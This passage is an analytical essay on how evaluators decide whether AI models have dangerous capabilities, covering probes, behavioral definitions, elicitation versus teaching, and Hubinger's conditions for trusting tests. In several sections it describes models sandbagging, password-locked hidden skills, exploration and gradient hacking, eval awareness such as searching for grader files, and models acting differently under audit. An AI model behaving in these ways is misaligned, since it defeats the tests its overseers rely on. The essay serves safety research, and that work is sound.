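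All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without reasoning first. Models also made more mistakes in later turns when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier ones.

A simple formula shows how much small errors matter. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a task of t steps is

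$$P(\text{finish}) = p^t$$

The simulated network attack called The Last Ones takes 32 steps. A model with a 95 percent chance of completing each step would finish the attack 19 percent of the time, and raising that chance to 99 percent would increase the completion rate to 72 percent. These figures are only a guide, because real models recover from some mistakes and steps differ in difficulty.

Finding the flaw, as the invented probe did in 41 of the 50 exercises, is likewise only one step of an attack. But the formula gives testers a reason to stay cautious when a model fails a long task, since a slightly more reliable model might pass. Reasoning greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four additions in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100 and GPT-5 did more than 2,100.

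### What should an alarm set off?

Internal evidence can be useful without settling whether a model has a capability. If it suggests that the model has one, the developer could try harder to elicit it, leave a wider safety margin, or stop arguing that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. A negative result wouldn't justify less caution, so a high miss rate would be less dangerous. However, false alarms would lead the developer to take these steps unnecessarily.

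More elicitation is the least burdensome response to an alarm. In the invented group of 820 models, the probe flags 174. If testers spend another week on each flagged model and find the dangerous skill in half of the 14 that have it, they find one dangerous model for about every 25 weeks of work. The weeks spent on the other 160 still have some value because they produce more reliable scores, and nobody restricts a harmless model because of the alarm alone.

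A probe used as an alarm has to distinguish some models or tests from others. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified as test-like 94 percent of the prompts in one collection of sandbagging tests and every prompt in a collection about insider trading. It also mistook some ordinary users' math questions for tests. If a probe flags nearly every evaluation, testers have a reason to write more realistic ones, but they can't use the probe to choose which low scores to investigate.

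A wider margin means that more models need stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer's threshold is 20 of the 50 hacking exercises, and it normally requires a score below 15 to be safe. After an alarm, it might require a score below 10. The invented model, which solved ten, would then need stronger safeguards, while a model that solved two would be unaffected. False alarms therefore hurt only developers whose models score fairly close to the threshold, and the users who would run into needless refusals or delays. The probe can't show how wide the margin should be, so the developer would have to choose the width before seeing the result. Otherwise it could choose a width that lets its model pass.

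The most drastic option is a veto, which would bar a developer from using the inability argument until someone has explained the alarm. The developer could still release the model by showing that its safeguards were good enough. For an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, the veto might amount to a ban. With the invented probe, 92 percent of vetoes would apply to models that lack the skill, and developers would soon stop taking the probe seriously.

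If the false alarm rate were 1 percent instead of 20, the probe would flag eight harmless models along with the 14 dangerous ones, and 64 percent of the vetoes would be justified. That might be tolerable for a capability that could kill thousands of people. But to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, researchers would have to test the probe on about 300 unrelated models that lack the skill and get no false alarms. They would also need to be sure that those models lack the skill, which a failed elicitation can't prove. A veto would also give developers a motive to keep adjusting a model until the probe stopped flagging it, and that could remove the warning while leaving the skill in place.

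## Is a capability defined by behavior?

An evaluator could object that all these calculations treat a dangerous skill as a hidden fact about a model, which elicitation and probes each detect with some error, much as two medical tests might detect the same infection. But a skill may be defined by behavior instead. A doctor can examine a runner's heart and legs and predict that she can run a four-minute mile, but being able to run one just means running one when the track is dry and she is rested and trying. If she fails under every favorable condition, the prediction was wrong, even if her heart looked good.

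If a model's capabilities are defined by its behavior, evaluators would have a reason to prefer behavioral tests however good probes became, because a task result would be an instance of what they want to measure and an activation would only be a sign of it.

Machine learning researchers often define capabilities by behavior. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a consistent pattern in a model's behavior across groups of similar test questions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task if its probability of solving the task within a computing budget is above a chosen level. But the paper adds that passing this level ensures the model has the "intrinsic features" the task requires, which sounds like a claim about what is inside the model.

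Evaluators need a reason to define a capability by success at a task. If they simply adopt that definition, anyone who thinks a capability is something inside the model would reply that they have changed the subject.

### Success when the model tries

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, sets two requirements for any good definition of a capability. The definition has to require reliability, because a program that prints random text could produce a correct proof by luck and still be unable to do mathematics. It also has to allow for failures in bad conditions. In the paper's example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he doesn't lose that ability when dim light causes him to make mistakes.

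Finally, it has to exclude coincidence. Kevin might sort every vase correctly only because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, a model told to answer "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right without adding. Harding and Sharadin also cite research on BERT, an older language model, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

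They think most practitioners assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. This assumption accounts for failures caused by poor conditions, but not for successes that are coincidental. So they borrow an old idea from philosophy, that a person can do something if she would succeed by trying. On their definition, a model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task.

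"Trying" in this sense doesn't require intentions. Evaluators test for it by changing the question. If they replace 23 with 24, the answer should change, and if they write "plus" instead of "+", it should stay the same. The model that always answers "57" fails the first check. Evaluators then discard every output that wasn't an attempt and score the rest.

The invented hacking model shows how this works. With a command line, it refused 18 of the 50 exercises and solved 5 of the other 32:

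$$\frac{5}{32} \approx 16\%$$

The low-refusal version attempted all 50 and solved 8, which is also 16 percent. Here the refusals affected how often the model tried but not its success rate when it tried. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human preferences usually has this effect. But they are wary of results from a model that tried only a narrow range of questions, and the 18 refused exercises could have been the ones it was best at.

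Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, evaluators may have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations, because outputs alone may not show what best explains them. Evaluators can also define success partly by internal states, for example by requiring the model to represent some property of its input. A developer therefore can't cite this definition as a reason to ignore activations.

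Whether success is a coincidence also matters less for dangerous capabilities than in the vase example. A model that recites a memorized weapon recipe may be unable to solve new chemistry problems, but a terrorist could still get the recipe from it. Harding and Sharadin have a narrower notion of ability for such cases, which covers only the conditions a model will actually meet. Kevin, for example, could earn a living at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorized. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to know about both the narrower ability and the general one.

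Refusal training that worked perfectly would pose a harder problem for the definition. No prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech, but it would presumably succeed if it tried, so the definition seems to imply that it still has the ability. Many people would say that the training had removed it. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the difficulty and point to an amendment, under which there must also be something the model is likely enough to do that would lead to success. The amended version gives the more useful answer for a closed model, but the original may be better for an open-weight model, since an attacker can remove the refusals.

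### What a system knows and what it does

On the rival view, a capability is an underlying structure that behavior reveals imperfectly. Cognitive scientists call the structure competence and the behavior performance, a distinction introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as the internal states and rules that ultimately explain a capacity. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know how to conjugate "swim". They also know the grammar of nested clauses but lose track of sentences with too many of them, because their working memory is limited.

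Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that poor motor control was the cause, so they put on puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in midair. Infants stared longer at the floating object, which suggests that they had expected it to fall.

Sometimes a subject keeps failing whatever accommodations researchers make. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so Firestone is more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Evaluators likewise become more confident that a model lacks a capability when it still fails after they have given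 it tools and removed its refusals.

Firestone wants researchers to compare people and machines under similar conditions. Some image classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer that a picture looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. They confidently label some meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", a mistake people seem unlikely to make. But when Zhou and Firestone gave people a few labels from the same list, their choices tended to match the machines' more often than chance would predict. In other tests, nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers this a deep failure because neither limited visual resolution nor a limited choice of answers could explain it.

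Evaluators can accept this distinction and keep testing behavior, as long as they remember that a failure may come from the test conditions. The distinction seems to favor internal evidence, since competence is internal, but the psychologists never looked inside the infants. They found a better behavioral test, one that didn't require grasping anything.

Capability evaluators usually need to know what a model can do, though what it knows is also worth studying. An infant can expect a cup to fall before she can set one down on a table, and someone deciding whether to leave her alone with fragile dishes needs to know whether she can handle them. Similarly, a model might contain excellent knowledge of network intrusion, but if no prompt, tool or training could turn that knowledge into an attack, nobody could use the model to attack a network.

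### A locked model and a badly formatted answer

The two views agree that a password-locked model has the capability even when it is locked. The model reliably succeeds when the prompt contains the password, and the structure behind that success is present with or without it. The password is a background condition like any other, and it doesn't give away the answer, whereas a prompt containing the solution would.

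Evaluators who don't have the password can't easily apply the behavioral definition. A locked model imitates a weaker one, so its wrong answer to a mathematics problem will probably change if testers change the numbers, and may well stay the same if they only reword the problem. The model would then pass Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, and the testers would conclude that it had tried and failed. The definition implies that the model has the skill, because it succeeds under some condition, but doesn't help testers find that condition. Evidence from inside the model that it wasn't doing its best could at least give them a reason to keep looking.

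A model can also fail a test only because of the format of its answers. For example, it may work out that the answer is B and write a full sentence when the grading program accepts only a single letter. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* treats one such failure as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, since the fault may lie in how the grader reads answers. Harding and Sharadin mention that GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because the grader couldn't handle a superficial change in how the model laid out its code. Both views count such a model as capable, and a person could find the problem by reading the transcripts, without a probe.

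The conclusion is less clear when the format is part of the task. Code with a missing bracket doesn't run, so a model that always leaves one out never completes an attack by itself. But an attacker could add the bracket with a short script and complete the attack. An evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with an attacker before either definition gives an answer.

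### When does training start to teach?

Suppose a model fails every hacking exercise, then passes after training on 100,000 worked solutions. The trained version is capable on either view. It is much less clear whether the original was, because an untrained network of the same size might also pass after enough training.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so they count a fine-tuned model as a new model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and initial training. But if a little fine-tuning is enough for the model to show an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest using the computing power required as a rough measure of how hard the ability is to elicit.

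A change in the weights is an awkward criterion for deciding when training has produced a new model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that fine-tuning can optimize any part of a model or an addition to it, including a "soft prompt", a set of trained numbers placed before the user's text. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so Harding and Sharadin could treat it as a background condition. Testers could then get similar gains from training the weights and from training a soft prompt, but have to say that only the first produced a new model. How much the training added to the model seems more important than whether it changed the weights.

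Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured this by limiting how many parameters training could change. They picked the parameters at random, trained only those, and calculated how much of the gain from full fine-tuning they had recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_k - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

Here s₀ is the pretrained model's score, s_full is its score after full fine-tuning, and s_k is its score after fine-tuning only k parameters. If full fine-tuning raises the score from 30 to 70 percent and fine-tuning only k parameters raises it to 50 percent, the smaller change has recovered half the gap.

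Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

These numbers are tiny for models that typically have billions of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, or about two sentences of plain text. A biology course wouldn't fit in two sentences, so most of the knowledge behind the first half of the gain must have been in the model already. Ten thousand parameters hold 20,000 bytes, or several pages, which could contain a useful recipe. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the rest of the gain came entirely from elicitation.

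Part of the gap may also have been due to format, since a pretrained model has had little practice answering questions the way a test expects. Learning to reply with a single letter takes very little information. Donoway and colleagues describe their approach only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

A related measure counts the information that a model absorbs from its training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples don't cleanly separate the two. It instead adds up how surprising each right answer is to the model just before the model trains on it, then subtracts how surprising the same answers are to the finished model:

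$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_n(y_i)$$

In this formula, pᵢ₋₁ is the probability the model gives the right answer y to example i after training on all the earlier examples, and pₙ is the probability after training on all n examples. A right answer takes 4 bits to encode if the model gives it a probability of 1/16, and 1 bit if the probability is 1/2.

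Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 examples. Both start at 4 bits per answer and end at 1 bit, so their final scores are about the same. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, for a total of 1,003 bits. The finished model would need 1,000 bits for the same examples, so the difference is 3 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 2.5 bits per answer, so its total is 2,500 bits and the difference is 1,500. The first model apparently had to learn little more than what the task was, while the second had to learn how to do it.

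*Bits That Count* found that eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that a single demonstration unlocked most of a hidden skill.

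Some cases will remain hard to classify. Suppose a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with a probability of 80 percent and can't recover from mistakes. Training then raises that to 98 percent:

$$0.80^{32} \approx 0.0008 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

The model finished about one attack in 1,260 before training and about half afterward. One could say the training elicited the attack, since the model could already do every step, or taught it, since the model had almost never finished one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* allows for such cases between tasks a model almost never solves and tasks it solves reliably, but someone has to choose what success rate counts as reliable. Before the training, someone who could try a thousand times would have had a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

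### Who needs to know the difference

An attacker who can train a model doesn't care whether the training revealed a skill or created it. Testers who stand in for attackers don't have to decide which happened either, but they do need to record how much the training cost and what data it used. The data matters because someone who has to teach a model how to make a pathogen needs many correct examples, and anyone who has those already knows a good deal about making pathogens. If one example is enough, many more people could train the model.

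What a model can do unaided matters more. The company that fears its coding model will plant security flaws on its own initiative might fine-tune a copy to plant them. If the copy needs thousands of demonstrations, the company learns little about the original. If it needs only one, the original probably already had the skill, and an unusual request from a user might be enough to bring it out.

Mistaking teaching for elicitation does little to weaken an argument that a model lacks a capability. If testers have taught a copy of the model everything they can and it still fails, they have better reason to think the original would fail than if they had only prompted the copy. The mistake does cause false alarms, because testers may attribute to the original a skill they gave the copy.

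### When to trust a behavioral test

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defines capability evaluations much as Harding and Sharadin define capabilities. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he describes them as tests of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, while alignment evaluations test when it would try. He trusts behavioral evidence of capabilities because he thinks it would be hard for a model to keep failing while someone trained it to succeed, and this reason doesn't depend on his definition. How hard it would be depends on the kind of training, so he sets out what evaluators have to assume in each case.

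| Type of evaluation | What evaluators have to assume |
|---|---|
| Behavioral, with no training on the task | The model isn't gaming the evaluation |
| Behavioral, after reinforcement learning on the task | The model isn't avoiding the actions that would earn reward ("exploration hacking") |
| Behavioral, after training on examples from the same source as the test | The model isn't manipulating how training changes it ("gradient hacking") |
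| Based on understanding the model | Hubinger leaves this open, with three question marks |

Hubinger expects the first assumption to fail for advanced models. Even if testers tried to disguise every test as real use, a cautious model could assume it was being tested until it saw something testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Hobbhahn (2025) provides some evidence for this worry in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. According to a summary of the talk, awareness of being in a test rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Awareness makes deliberate underperformance possible, but doesn't by itself show that a model is underperforming.

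Testers usually choose reinforcement learning because they lack good demonstrations, but it has nothing to reward if the model never completes the dangerous task. Hubinger suggests first training on weak demonstrations and then rewarding better attempts. As long as the model can't distinguish the tasks people can demonstrate from those they can't, it can't identify when it could safely hold back.

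Training a model on examples removes this problem because the model doesn't choose the examples. To resist, it would have to predict how training will change it and arrange its thinking to prevent that. For example, it might commit to failing badly if it notices that its goals have changed, so that training would not change them. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust such tests until models are well beyond human ability, except where a model can edit its own weights or keep a record of its commitments.

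His single assumption isn't quite enough, though. Evaluators also have to assume their examples are good, since poor ones often left Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models performing far below their hidden level. A commenter on the essay warned that training a sufficiently powerful model on a dangerous task may itself be unsafe if nobody has checked the model's alignment first.

Hubinger had argued earlier in 2023 that evaluators should also test how well developers understand their models. He was concerned about testing alignment, because a deceptive model can easily behave well during a test and there is no correct answer to train it toward. He proposed that developers be required to show that they know what kind of model their training produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He also wanted to keep behavioral tests to measure capabilities and catch some deceptive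 models.

The main obstacle was that nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood a model. One candidate, causal scrubbing, checks whether an explanation is sufficient to account for a behavior, so it would accept the useless explanation that the whole model is responsible. Another reader replied that theories of complex systems can also fail outside the data researchers used to build them, so understanding offers no guarantee either. Hubinger thought behavioral tests would probably be fine for capabilities, so his essay gives little support for replacing those tests with probes. It supports looking inside the model mainly where a tendency, such as sandbagging, could spoil a capability test.

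### Access beyond inputs and outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to have enough access to run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and interpret its internals. The attacks and fine-tuning would produce more behavioral evidence, so an evaluator can accept their conclusion and still trust task results more than activations.

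*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. Auditors can also use the same methods on any model, however it works inside, and can easily repeat their queries. These are good practical reasons to start with black-box access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, which is too strong if the system can recognize an audit and act differently.

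The two positions are compatible, since black-box access could be necessary but not sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more access. When testing capabilities, they need it if a model might be holding back, because an auditor who can only send prompts cannot train the model on the task or check whether its activations suggest that it is trying.
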